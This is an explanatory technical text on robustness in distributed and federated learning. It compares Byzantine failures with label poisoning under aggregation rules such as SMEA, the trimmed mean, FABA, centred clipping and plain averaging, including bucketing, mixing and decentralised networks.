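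Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) is a robust rule. The server considers every group of $n-f$ messages, finds the direction in which each group's messages vary most, and averages the group for which this largest variance is smallest. If messages are single numbers, it averages the $n-f$ numbers with the lowest variance. The 2024 lower bound on training error applies to every rule, and SMEA matches it up to a constant factor.

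SMEA is sensitive to small changes because it chooses which group of workers to average. Suppose three workers send one number each and $f = 1$, so SMEA averages the two closest numbers. One of worker 1's ten examples then changes.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | SMEA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0 | −1 | 0.95 | 0.475 | −0.017 |
| One example changed | −0.1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.55 | −0.05 |

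The change moves the mean by only 0.033, but it makes SMEA average a different set of gradients, which reverses the direction of the step. In the proof the gradients don't depend on the model, so this happens in every round and the two models move steadily apart. The poisoned worker, which may be worker 2 or worker 3, only has to hold fixed data. Boudou and colleagues note that fixed poisoned data add no instability under plain averaging. The extra instability comes from the robust rule, though plain averaging may have a large training error instead.

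Let $C$ be the greatest length of any single-example gradient, $\gamma$ the step size and $T$ the number of rounds. For convex losses under data poisoning, the instability is at most

$$2\gamma C^2 T\left(\frac{f}{n-f} + \frac{1}{(n-f)J}\right),$$

and Boudou and colleagues construct a case that reaches this order. The upper limit follows from comparing one round of the two runs. The groups that SMEA selects differ in at most $f$ workers, each with a gradient no longer than $C$, which gives the first term. The changed example gives the second. The workers in both groups compute gradients of the same losses in both runs, and for a convex loss a small enough gradient step doesn't move two models apart.

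This last point fails for Byzantine workers, which can send unrelated messages in the two runs.

### Fifteen workers

An example with $n = 15$, $f = 5$ and $C = 1$ illustrates the proof for Byzantine workers. Five honest workers send 1 and five send $-1$, so the honest average is 0. The five Byzantine workers all send 2. SMEA averages ten messages and selects the five 2s and the five 1s, because their variance is 0.25, compared with 1 for the ten honest messages. Their average is 1.5, although no honest message is larger than 1.

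Now suppose one honest worker's only example changes, so that the worker sends 0 instead of 1. The Byzantine workers see this and switch to sending an enormous number. SMEA discards their messages and averages the honest ones, which gives $-0.1$. Changing one example has moved the step from 1.5 to $-0.1$, and the Byzantine workers can repeat this in every round.

A label-poisoned worker that fixes its dataset in advance can't send a gradient of length 2 when no example has a gradient longer than 1, and it can't change its labels in response to another worker's message.

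With $f = 7$, each Byzantine worker sends 2.51, and SMEA averages these messages with a single honest message of 1 to get 2.32. In general, when $f \ge n/3$, the instability under Byzantine workers is at least of order $\gamma C^2T\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$.

| 15 workers, one example each | $f = 5$ | $f = 7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under poisoning, $f/(n-f)$ | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Rate under Byzantine failure, $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ | 1.00 | 2.65 |
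| Ratio of the rates | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Most that poisoning can do, with constants | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| What the Byzantine attack above does | 1.60 | 2.45 |

The last two rows are in units of $\gamma C^2T$. With the constants included, the proven difference at 15 workers is only 33% for $f=5$ and 22% for $f=7$. The difference becomes large in big systems where nearly half the workers are bad. With 500 bad workers out of 1,001, poisoning can cause damage of at most 2.0, while the Byzantine attack reaches about 12.

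Stability gives only an upper limit on the gap between training loss and loss on new data, so Boudou and colleagues also construct a distribution on which the gap equals the instability divided by $4(n-f)$. Each worker has one example, and one honest worker's example is random. On this distribution, a Byzantine attack provably causes a larger gap than any data-poisoning attack, by a factor on the order of the ratio in the table.

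A numerical test used 15 workers, five steps and every $f$ from 1 to 7. The gap under poisoning closely matched the theoretical limit, which is 0.15 for $f = 5$ and 0.31 for $f = 7$. A Byzantine attack tailored to the setting caused a larger gap for every $f$. The model had one parameter and a linear loss, so the experiment confirms the formulas but is weak evidence about trained classifiers.

Boudou and colleagues also cite earlier experiments, such as the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, in which Byzantine attacks lowered test accuracy more than label flipping did. Test accuracy also drops when training itself fails, so these results don't show how much of the damage comes from poor generalisation.

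### What remains unproved below one third

The attack is much weaker with fewer than $n/3$ Byzantine workers. If $f = 4$, SMEA averages 11 messages, but the Byzantine workers and the larger honest group together send only 10. SMEA must then select messages from both honest groups, so the Byzantine workers have to send messages closer to the honest ones or theirs are discarded.

In this range, Boudou and colleagues prove only that the instability with Byzantine workers can reach the order of $f/(n-2f)$, which is within a constant factor of the rate for poisoning. Their upper bound for Byzantine workers is of order $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two. With one bad worker in 15, these expressions are about 0.08 and 0.27. They conjecture that the lower rate is correct for gradient descent with SMEA, in which case Byzantine workers would be worse than poisoned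 ones by only a constant factor. The numerical results also show a gap in this range, but they are not enough to determine how it grows.

This range also matters most in practice, since few operators expect a third of their workers to be bad. For non-convex losses, Boudou and colleagues give upper bounds for both threats but no matching lower bounds, so a gap between the two threats is plausible for deep networks but unproved.

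### The assumptions that decide the answer

The size of the messages matters most. The argument for poisoned workers extends to any bad worker whose messages have length at most $C$, even if it changes them at will. Up to $f$ such workers may be in both selected groups, and each can change its message by at most $2C$ between the runs. This adds another $f/(n-f)$ inside the brackets of the bound, so the bound keeps the same order for every $f$ below $n/2$. A server that knows $C$ can remove the gap in rates by shortening any message longer than $C$ to that length, which leaves honest messages unchanged. Softmax regression has such a limit on the length of honest messages, but a deep network has one only if its weights stay bounded.

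By the same argument, a worker that relabels its data in every round gains at most a constant factor over one with a fixed dataset in this convex setting, because its gradients still have length at most $C$. With $f = 5$ bad workers out of 15, switching from 1 to $-1$ when the honest example changes raises the instability to 2.0, compared with at most 1.2 for fixed data.

Under the squared penalty, the 2022 setting doesn't limit message size, so a poisoner with enough data can produce any message with labels alone. Capping the size of each user's dataset or using the plain-distance penalty would restrict the poisoner. In the 2024 comparison, the poisoned labels can be as extreme as the proof requires. But if the disturbance $A$ is small compared with $\xi$, a poisoned worker can't imitate the most unusual honest workers, and label poisoning may be weaker for training loss too.

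The gap on unseen data depends on how workers use their examples. In the main 2024 setting, honest workers draw fresh examples in every round, so the loss they minimise is the loss on new data, and both threats have the same order of error. Boudou and colleagues consider workers that reuse a fixed dataset, and their proof of a gap on unseen data gives each worker a single example. With many examples per worker and a model of limited size, training loss is close to the loss on new data for every model the attacker could steer towards. The difference between the two threats is then small, so it matters mainly when honest workers have few examples and a large share of the workers is bad.

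## When plain averaging beats robust aggregation

A server that guards against Byzantine workers has to discount unusual messages, and some of those come from honest workers with unusual data. If the bad workers can only corrupt labels, discounting these messages may hurt training more than it helps. Peng and colleagues proved a version of this claim in 2024 for workers that send full gradients, and extended it to single-example gradients with momentum in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. When honest workers' data differ enough, the mean aggregator has a better error guarantee than the trimmed mean, FABA or centred clipping, and it also gave higher accuracy in their experiments.

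### How close a robust rule can get to the honest average

Let $\bar y$ be the average of the $R$ honest messages. Peng and colleagues call a rule $\rho$-robust if, for any $W$ messages and whichever $R$ of them are honest,

$$\|\text{Agg}(y_1,\dots,y_W) - \bar y\| \;\le\; \rho\,\max_{w\in\mathcal R}\|y_w-\bar y\|.$$

The right-hand side contains only honest messages, so the guarantee holds however extreme the bad messages are, even if they come from Byzantine workers. The mean is not $\rho$-robust for any $\rho$, because one Byzantine worker can move it arbitrarily far.

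No rule can make $\rho$ arbitrarily small, because no server can reliably tell an honest outlier from a bad one. If nine of ten workers send 0 and one sends 1, a $\rho$-robust rule must return 0, since the nine could be the honest ones. If the 1 is honest instead, the honest average is 1/9, and the rule's error is an eighth of the distance to the farthest honest message. In general,

$$\rho \ge \min\Big\{\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta},\,1\Big\},$$

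which is 0.125 for one bad worker in ten, 0.75 for three in ten, and 1 from one third upwards. At $\delta \ge \tfrac12$, no $\rho$-robust rule exists.

### From one round to the whole of training

With full gradients, the error of the mean in a single round comes entirely from the poisoned workers:

$$\text{Mean} - \bar y = \frac1W\sum_{w\ \text{poisoned}} (\tilde y_w - \bar y).$$

The sum has $\delta W$ terms, each of length at most the disturbance $A$, so the error is at most $\delta A$. For a $\rho$-robust rule, the error is at most $\rho\xi$ by definition.

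To see what this does to training, write the combined message as $\nabla f(x^t) + e^t$, where $e^t$ is the error. If gradients change by at most $L$ times the distance between two models, and the step size $\gamma$ is at most $1/L$, then one step gives

$$f(x^{t+1}) \le f(x^t) - \frac\gamma2\|\nabla f(x^t)\|^2 + \frac\gamma2\|e^t\|^2.$$

Adding this up over $T$ rounds and rearranging yields

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f(x^t)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(f(x^0)-f^*)}{\gamma T} + \max_t\|e^t\|^2,$$

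where $f^*$ is a lower limit on the loss. The first term vanishes as training continues. The second remains, and it is at most $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule.

The published theorems have larger constants. The 2024 version has a factor of 10 because it bounds the error of one selected model instead of an average over rounds, and the 2025 version has a factor of 15 because of momentum and sampling noise. Each factor applies to both kinds of rule, so comparing the rules still means comparing $\delta A$ with $\rho\xi$.

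Sampling noise adds terms that shrink as the number of rounds grows, but these terms are larger for robust rules. The proof multiplies the noise variance by $R + 1/R$ for a robust rule and by 2 for the mean. A robust rule's error depends on the most unusual honest message, and the proof bounds the noise in that message by the total noise of all $R$ honest workers.

The mean has a smaller error bound than a robust rule when $A/\xi < \rho/\delta$. Given the limit on $\rho$, this holds for every robust rule if $A < 1.25\,\xi$ when one worker in ten is poisoned, or if $A < 2.5\,\xi$ when three in ten are. If the data are i.i.d., the robust rule has the smaller bound, because honest workers barely differ and $\xi$ is therefore close to zero, while $A$ is not.

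When $A \le \xi$, the bound derived above is within a factor of four of the improved lower bound of $\delta^2A^2/4$ for servers that don't know which workers are poisoned. The mean's guarantee also holds when most workers are poisoned, but it is of little use there. With $\delta = 0.6$, the error can reach $0.6A$, which may be larger than the norm of the honest gradient.

### The error rates

Peng and colleagues derive $\rho$ for three robust rules and compare the resulting errors when the data are so heterogeneous that $A$ and $\xi$ have the same order. The numbers below are for $A = \xi = 1$ and omit constant factors.

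| Rule | Error rate | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.3$ | $\delta = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 | 20 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9.0 | No guarantee |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\,\xi^2$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.20 |
| Lower bound | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.20 |

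With few poisoned workers, the trimmed mean and FABA are nearly as good as the mean. The trimmed mean's rate grows without bound as the fraction of poisoned workers $\delta$ approaches one half, and FABA's does so as $\delta$ approaches one third, while the mean's rate grows slowly.

The row for the trimmed mean omits more than a constant. The proved value is

$$\rho = \frac{3\delta}{1-2\delta}\,\min\{\sqrt D, \sqrt R\},$$

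where $D$ is the number of parameters. Almost every model has more parameters than there are workers, so the squared error contains an extra factor of $R$. With 20 workers, two of them poisoned, the proved $\rho^2$ is 2.5 for the trimmed mean, 2.4 for centred clipping and 0.08 for FABA, against a $\delta^2$ of 0.01 for the mean.

A small example shows that the missing factor matters. Suppose ten workers each send an update that changes one parameter by 1, with a different parameter for each worker, and the tenth worker is poisoned. The average of the nine honest updates is 1/9 in nine parameters and 0 in the tenth. For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the single 1 and one of the nine 0s and returns 0, so the model doesn't change. The plain mean returns 0.1 in every parameter. Its squared error relative to the honest average is 0.011, compared with 0.111 for the trimmed mean.

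In this example $\xi^2$ is 0.89, so the trimmed mean's squared error is an eighth of $\xi^2$, or $\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,\xi^2$. Under the rate in the table, it would be at most a sixty-fourth of $\xi^2$. The same happens with more workers if groups as large as the number of trimmed values share each parameter, so the trimmed mean's worst-case squared error is at least of order $\delta\xi^2$. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, prove a matching upper bound for small $\delta$ that depends on neither the number of parameters nor the number of workers. The mean's advantage over the trimmed mean is therefore larger than the published rates suggest.

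For FABA and centred clipping, the comparison is between upper bounds, and a rule with a larger upper bound does not necessarily have a larger error. In the example, all ten messages are equally far from the overall average, so FABA drops an arbitrary one. Its squared error is 0 if it drops the poisoned worker's message and 0.025 otherwise. Centred clipping with a wide enough radius clips nothing and returns the mean.

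### Accuracy with ten workers

Peng and colleagues tested the mean, the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter. They used the same three models and two flipping attacks as when they measured $\xi$ and $A$, again with one poisoned worker among ten.

With i.i.d. data, all rules came close to the accuracy of averaging without an attack, except that the mean was visibly worse than the others in softmax regression, and centred clipping was less accurate on CIFAR-10 under dynamic flipping. With the Dirichlet split at $\beta = 1$, FABA and LFighter did best in softmax regression, and the perceptron lost little accuracy under any rule. On CIFAR-10, the mean did as well as FABA and LFighter, and the trimmed mean did worst.

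With one class per worker, every rule was less accurate than the unattacked baseline, and the mean was the most accurate rule for all three models. The trimmed mean failed completely for the two neural networks, as the ten-parameter example would suggest. With two or three poisoned workers, all rules became less accurate on this split, but the mean generally remained the most accurate. Peng and colleagues later described LFighter as designed for low heterogeneity and extended their claim about averaging to networks without a server.

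A larger set of runs, with the perceptron and static flipping, varied both the skew of the data and the share of flipped labels. The table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, for a quarter of these runs.

| $\beta$ | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
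| 1 | 100% | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.7 | 92.3 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The rows with no flipped labels show how much accuracy is lost by discarding honest workers. All ten workers are honest in those rows, yet at $\beta = 0.01$ the trimmed mean scores 14.5 points lower than plain averaging. FABA and LFighter score nearly eight points lower, close to what a model would lose if it never learned one digit.

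Across the 36 combinations of skew and flipping, the mean was best in 21, LFighter in 11 and FABA in four. The mean was best at one of the six flipping levels when $\beta = 5$, the most even split, and at all six when $\beta = 0.01$. It did best where the data were skewed or few labels were wrong, as the theory predicts.

LFighter did better than the mean, however, when all of the poisoned worker's labels were flipped, reaching 92.1% against 87.6% when averaged over the six levels of skew. At $\beta = 0.1$, where the data are already quite uneven, LFighter was 11 points ahead. Much of the mean's overall lead thus comes from settings with a weak attack or none.

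The robust rules sometimes did better under stronger poisoning. At $\beta = 0.05$, FABA reached 85.7% with 60% of the labels flipped and 93.9% with 80%. FABA always removes one worker per round. A mildly poisoned worker probably looked less unusual than some honest worker with rare digits, so FABA removed the honest one, while a heavily poisoned worker stood out enough to be removed instead.

Peng and colleagues define the trimmed mean and FABA so that both use the exact number of poisoned workers. A real server would have to guess this number, so the comparison favours the robust rules. However, the table of results gives only one accuracy for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs. Under full flipping, the mean's accuracy was 83.3%, 85.7%, 83.1% and 85.1% as $\beta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.01. This shows no clear trend, and the result may depend heavily on which digits the poisoned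 worker held.

These experiments also use only ten workers, and the server receives updates from all of them in every round, whereas a large federated system samples a few workers per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that plain averaging held up well at production scale, but the poisoned fraction in their tests was 0.1% or less.

### When the poisoned worker owns a class

Giving each worker a single class makes the mean look better than it might under other splits. Suppose the poisoned worker holds all the nines and relabels them as zeros. No honest worker has a nine, so there are no correctly labeled nines to contradict the wrong labels. A sufficiently flexible model can fit the labels of all ten workers at once by classifying nines as zeros and every other digit correctly.

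Excluding the poisoned worker would not help much, because the model would then have no nines to train on. With or without that worker, the best attainable accuracy is roughly nine tenths of the baseline. The experiment therefore shows that robust rules lose more than this one class, which is a real disadvantage, but it is a poor test of whether averaging can overcome wrong labels that conflict with correct ones. Dynamic flipping is a harder test because its labels change with the model and leave no fixed pattern to fit, and the mean was still the most accurate rule there.

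The accuracy figures also don't measure the training objective, which covers only the honest workers' data. Those data contain no nines, while the test set contains all ten digits.

The Dirichlet splits mostly avoid this problem because several workers can hold the same digit. At $\beta = 0.03$ under full flipping, LFighter reached 94.0% against 83.1% for the mean, which suggests that removing the poisoned worker barely reduced accuracy. The same may be true at $\beta = 0.01$. If the poisoned worker had held every image of some digit, flipping 60% of the labels would have made most labels for that digit wrong, and the mean should have misclassified it. The mean still reached 93.6% with 60% flipping, so other workers probably held a fair number of correctly labeled images of each digit. Higher accuracy than the mean's 85.1% under full flipping was therefore probably possible, even though none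 of the other four rules achieved it.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Two existing techniques aim to improve robust rules on heterogeneous data by mixing the workers' messages before the rule combines them. Peng and colleagues cite both techniques but did not test them.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes a method in which the server shuffles the messages, splits them into buckets of $s$ and averages each bucket. The robust rule is then applied to the bucket averages. These averages are more alike than the original messages, since their variance is smaller by a factor of $s$. But one bad message corrupts the average of its bucket. If five of 25 workers are bad and $s = 2$, up to five of the 13 buckets are bad, which raises the bad share from 20% to as much as 38%.

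Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST data sorted by class among the workers. One experiment had no attacker, but each digit had fewer images than the one before. In the other, the digits were balanced and five of the 25 workers ran the mimic attack, sending copies of one honest worker's message. The table gives accuracy in per cent, before and after the server added bucketing with $s = 2$.

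| Rule | No attacker | With bucketing | Mimic | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

The mimic attack breaks the protocol, so it is not label poisoning. But a copied honest message is no farther from the honest average than the honest messages are, so $A \le \xi$ and the bound for the mean applies. The mean also did best under this attack, which is independent evidence that the size of the disturbance matters more than whether it comes from labels. Bucketing brought the geometric median within two points of the mean in both experiments, and centred clipping was already close to the mean without it.

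Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each message with the average of the $n-f$ messages closest to it, including itself, where $f$ of the $n$ workers are bad. It uses no random shuffling. A robust rule then combines the $n$ averages. The server has to compare every pair of messages, so the computation grows with the square of the number of workers.

In the example with ten workers and ten parameters, all messages are equally far apart, so each blend leaves out one arbitrary worker. If the ten blends leave out ten different workers, each parameter has nine values of 1/9 and one 0. The trimmed mean then returns 1/9 for every parameter, and its squared error drops from 0.111 to 0.012, close to the mean's 0.011. Bucketing in pairs does not help the trimmed mean here, because only one of the five bucket averages is non-zero for each parameter, and the trimmed mean discards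 it.

Mixing doesn't protect a single honest worker whose value is far from the others. If five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6, with $f = 1$, mixing changes each of the first four values to 1.05 and the last to 2.33. The trimmed mean then returns 1.05, about half the correct average of 2.04.

The guarantee of Allouah and colleagues uses a constant $\kappa$, which limits a rule's squared error to $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest messages from their mean. Mixing changes this constant to at most

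$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

Any rule with a moderate $\kappa$ reaches an error of order $\delta$, the best possible against Byzantine workers under this measure. In theory, the mean still has a smaller error, of order $\delta^2A^2$, in its intended setting, where all honest workers are about equally unusual and $A$ is close to $\xi$.

In practice the gap may be small. Allouah and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them bad, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The figures below are averages over five runs with label flipping. Accuracy was 98.0% without bad workers.

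| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.8% | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 33.3% | 70.2% | 93.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.9% | 70.2% | 94.8% |
| Geometric median | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.2% |

Mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy by 58 points and cut the standard deviation between runs from 21 points to 2. The geometric median withstood this attack without mixing, and Peng and colleagues did not test that rule either. The table doesn't include plain averaging under attack, so we can't tell from it whether plain averaging would have matched these results. With mixing, the trimmed mean also kept accuracy at 79% or more under four other attacks, all Byzantine.

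The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of the 2024 paper *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators*. On very heterogeneous data, the mean beats several robust rules used on their own. The evidence does not yet include a comparison with the same rules when mixing is applied first.

### Late in training and under chosen labels

The constants $A$ and $\xi$ apply to every possible model, so they do not show how the disturbance and the heterogeneity change during training. A large model may eventually fit the data of all honest workers, in which case their gradients, and the differences between them, approach zero. Wrong labels that conflict with correct ones keep producing large gradients, so near the end of training the disturbance can be much larger than the heterogeneity.

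Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a robust rule can exploit this. They assume that the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean is at most $B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, so it vanishes at the solution. If $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant of the robust rule, the remaining error goes to zero even with Byzantine workers. Plain averaging has no such guarantee. But the condition is strict. In the ten-parameter example, $B^2$ is 8, while the limit for $\delta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$ is 0.17. The theorem therefore supports robust rules when workers are fairly similar, but it doesn't cover the extreme splits on which the mean did best.

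An attacker can also choose labels more cleverly than static or dynamic flipping does. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) designed an attack specifically against the mean in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. The attacker controls some of the examples in each round, can read the model and the gradients, and may flip a limited number of labels. It picks the labels that turn the average gradient as far as possible against the clean gradient $g$.

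In softmax regression, this is easy to compute because each label has a separate effect. Let $g_k$ be the block of $g$ for class $k$. Relabelling an example with features $a$ from $b$ to $\tilde b$ lowers the inner product between the poisoned gradient and $g$ by

$$\frac{\langle g_{\tilde b},a\rangle - \langle g_b,a\rangle}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples in the round. The attacker finds the best wrong label for each example it controls and flips those with the largest reductions, up to its limit. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice of labels does better in a single round, though a different sequence might do more damage over the whole of training.

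Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable, and flips chosen by the attacker did far more harm than the same number of random ones. For a fixed number of flips, an attacker could gain more from access to more examples than from being allowed to flip a larger share of them. The attack also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, where its effect approached that of ALIE, an attack in which workers write their messages directly.

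These results are consistent with the bound for the mean. If all examples have features of length $\|a\|$, changing 5% of the labels moves the average softmax gradient by at most $0.05\sqrt2\,\|a\| \approx 0.07\,\|a\|$. This is small compared with the gradient at the start of training, but late in training the correct gradient for a well-classified image is much smaller, and the change can outweigh it. Bounding the squared gradient also doesn't bound the loss of accuracy.

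The workers in this attack draw their data from a common pool, where the theory of Peng and colleagues does not favour the mean anyway. The attack hurt both the mean and the trimmed mean, so it gives no clear reason to prefer either. No one has tested how the mean compares with robust rules when the data are strongly heterogeneous and an attacker optimises the labels.

### The recommendation and what it requires

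Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when the data are sufficiently heterogeneous or the disturbance from label poisoning is comparable to the heterogeneity of the honest gradients. A practical advantage of the mean is that the server needs no estimate of the number of poisoned workers and no clipping radius, although the operator has to know several other things.

The most important assumption is that bad workers follow the protocol, which verified software or proofs of correct computation can help to ensure. An easier but partial safeguard is to cap the length of every message at $C$, the greatest length of an honest message. Every bad message is then within $2C$ of the honest average, so the bound for the mean holds with $A = 2C$ even for Byzantine workers, although $2C$ may be much larger than the disturbance wrong labels would cause.

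The operator also needs a rough idea of $A$ and $\xi$, which the server can't compute without knowing which workers have corrupted labels. The operator can estimate both in a pilot with trusted workers, by measuring the spread of their gradients, then flipping the labels of some workers and measuring how far those workers' gradients move. The operator should try several flipping rules, since $A$ depends on the labels an attacker picks, and check that all workers scale their features the same way. A simpler test is to train on the trusted workers' clean data with both the mean and a robust rule. If the robust rule does much worse than the mean, that suggests it is discarding useful messages. In the runs with no flipped labels, the trimmed mean lost 0.4 points at $\beta = 1$, 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 14.5 at $\beta = 0.01$.

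Finally, the choice of rule depends on which mistakes matter to the operator. These experiments measured overall accuracy under attacks that change labels in every class the poisoned worker holds. Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class, as it did in the dog-and-cat attack of Tolpegin and colleagues. An operator who cares about one rare disease or one kind of fraud can't rely on the mean's good overall accuracy and should measure recall for that class under each rule.

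## Label poisoning in networks without a server

Some systems train without a server, because a server can fail or become a bottleneck, or because devices such as sensors can only reach others nearby. In decentralised training, every worker keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with its neighbours, the workers it is directly linked to. Each worker receives only a few of the models, so a robust rule has fewer models to compare, and the position of the poisoned workers in the network can matter as much as their number.

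Peng and colleagues describe their January 2026 paper as the first to study how averaging copes with label poisoning in such networks. Their main experiments use three networks, each with nine honest workers and one poisoned worker:

- **Two-castle:** every worker has links to all the others except one.
- **Line:** the workers form a row, and the poisoned worker separates the honest ones into two groups.
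- **Fan:** the honest workers form a row, and the poisoned worker is a hub with a link to all nine.

### Averaging with neighbours

In each round, every worker takes a gradient step on its own data, sends the resulting model to its neighbours, and combines their models with its own. Poisoned workers follow these steps too. With the weighted mean, worker $w$ combines the models $x_v$ as

$$x_w^{\text{new}} = \sum_v E_{wv}\,x_v,$$

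where $E_{wv}$ is zero if workers $w$ and $v$ have no link. The table of weights $E$ is called the mixing matrix. It should be doubly stochastic, which means that its weights are non-negative and that every row and every column adds up to 1. The rows make each new model a proper average. The columns give every worker's model the same total weight in the network.

The fan shows why the columns should sum to 1. If each worker weights all the models it holds equally, the hub has 23% of the long-run influence on the network, because it has so many neighbours. The Metropolis-Hastings rule prevents this. It gives a link the weight $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the larger of the two workers' neighbour counts, and each worker puts its remaining weight on its own model. Every link to the hub then has weight 1/10, and the hub's influence is 10%, the same as any other worker's. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized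 Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) shows that without a doubly stochastic matrix, training minimises an unequally weighted average of the workers' losses.

Because the columns add up to 1, mixing does not change the average of all the models. Only the gradient steps change it:

$$\bar x^{\,\text{new}} = \bar x - \frac{\gamma}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} \nabla \hat f_w(x_w),$$

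where $\hat f_w$ is worker $w$'s loss with whatever labels it holds. If all the workers had the same model, this would be exactly the step a server takes with the plain mean. The final error therefore has the same order as with a server, $\delta^2A^2$, plus terms caused by disagreement between the workers, which shrink as training gets longer and the steps smaller.

Peng and colleagues call this result topology-independent, but the term applies only to the final error. With Metropolis-Hastings weights, one round of mixing in the two-castle network cuts disagreement by a factor of nine. Halving the disagreement can take about five rounds in the fan and 21 in the line. The line may therefore need much longer training to reach the same error.

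### Global and local contamination

The global contamination rate $\delta$ is the fraction of all workers that are poisoned. The local contamination rate $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest poisoned share among the models that any one honest worker combines, including its own. In the fan, an honest worker at the end of the row combines its own model with its neighbour's and the hub's. The local rate is therefore 1/3, although only a tenth of the workers are poisoned.

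A robust rule depends on the local rate because each worker evaluates its neighbours' models without access to the rest of the network. When the disturbance $A$ and the heterogeneity $\xi$ are of the same order, Peng and colleagues give the final error, up to constant factors, as $\delta^2\xi^2$ for the weighted mean and $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$ for the best robust rule in a certain class.

| Network | Global rate | Local rate | Robust error ÷ weighted-mean error |
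|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | 1/10 | 1/9 | 1.23 |
| Fan | 1/10 | 1/3 | 11.1 |

The ratio of 1.23 is too small to predict which rule will do better, since the unknown constants could easily outweigh it. The ratio for the fan is more meaningful. The ratio can also favour the robust rule. If 30 of 100 workers are poisoned, but are mostly linked to one another and make up at most a twentieth of any honest worker's inputs, the robust rule's rate is 36 times lower.

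A small example on the fan shows how a robust rule can lose so much. Each worker fits a single number. Honest workers 2, 5 and 8 in the row have data that favour 1, while the other six honest workers and the poisoned hub have data that favour 0. The best model for the honest workers is 3/9, or 0.33. Every honest worker's inputs include exactly one model from workers 2, 5 and 8, and the median ignores it. The hub's ten inputs include only three such models, so the median ignores them too. If all workers start from the same model, the whole network settles at 0, and a third of the honest workers have no effect on the result. With the weighted mean, the network settles near 0.30, the average over all ten workers.

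If the data of all nine honest workers favour 0 and the hub's data favour 1, the median returns 0 and the weighted mean settles near 0.1. Either rule can therefore perform better on the same network, depending on how much the honest workers' data differ.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) call the total fraction of Byzantine workers irrelevant in a network, because such a worker can send a different message along each link. The relevant measure is how much link weight these workers control around honest ones. In their example, two fully connected groups of honest workers share a single link, and one Byzantine worker has a link to each group. By pretending to be a whole group with different values, the Byzantine worker can prevent the real groups from finding their common average. A label-poisoned worker can't do this, because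 it sends all its neighbours the same model, which differs from a correctly computed average by one gradient step.

### What the guarantee for robust rules requires

With a server, all workers receive the same model. In a network, a robust rule must also bring the workers to agreement, and some rules fail at this even when every worker is honest. Wu and colleagues give an example with six honest workers in two groups of three, where each worker is linked to both others in its own group and to two workers in the other group. One group starts at the value $z_1$, the other at $z_2$, and each worker's data favour the value it already has. Counting its own value, each worker sees three copies of its group's value and two of the other's, so taking the median leaves every worker where it started and the groups never agree.

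Peng and colleagues prove their guarantee for robust rules under two conditions, $\lambda < 1$ and $\rho < (1-\lambda)/4$. The contraction constant $\rho$ has the same role as with a server, except that the target for each worker is a weighted average of its honest inputs. The number $\lambda$ measures how far these weights are from an equal average over all honest workers. For a doubly stochastic rule, $\lambda$ is the largest sum, for any one worker, of the absolute differences between its weights and equal weights.

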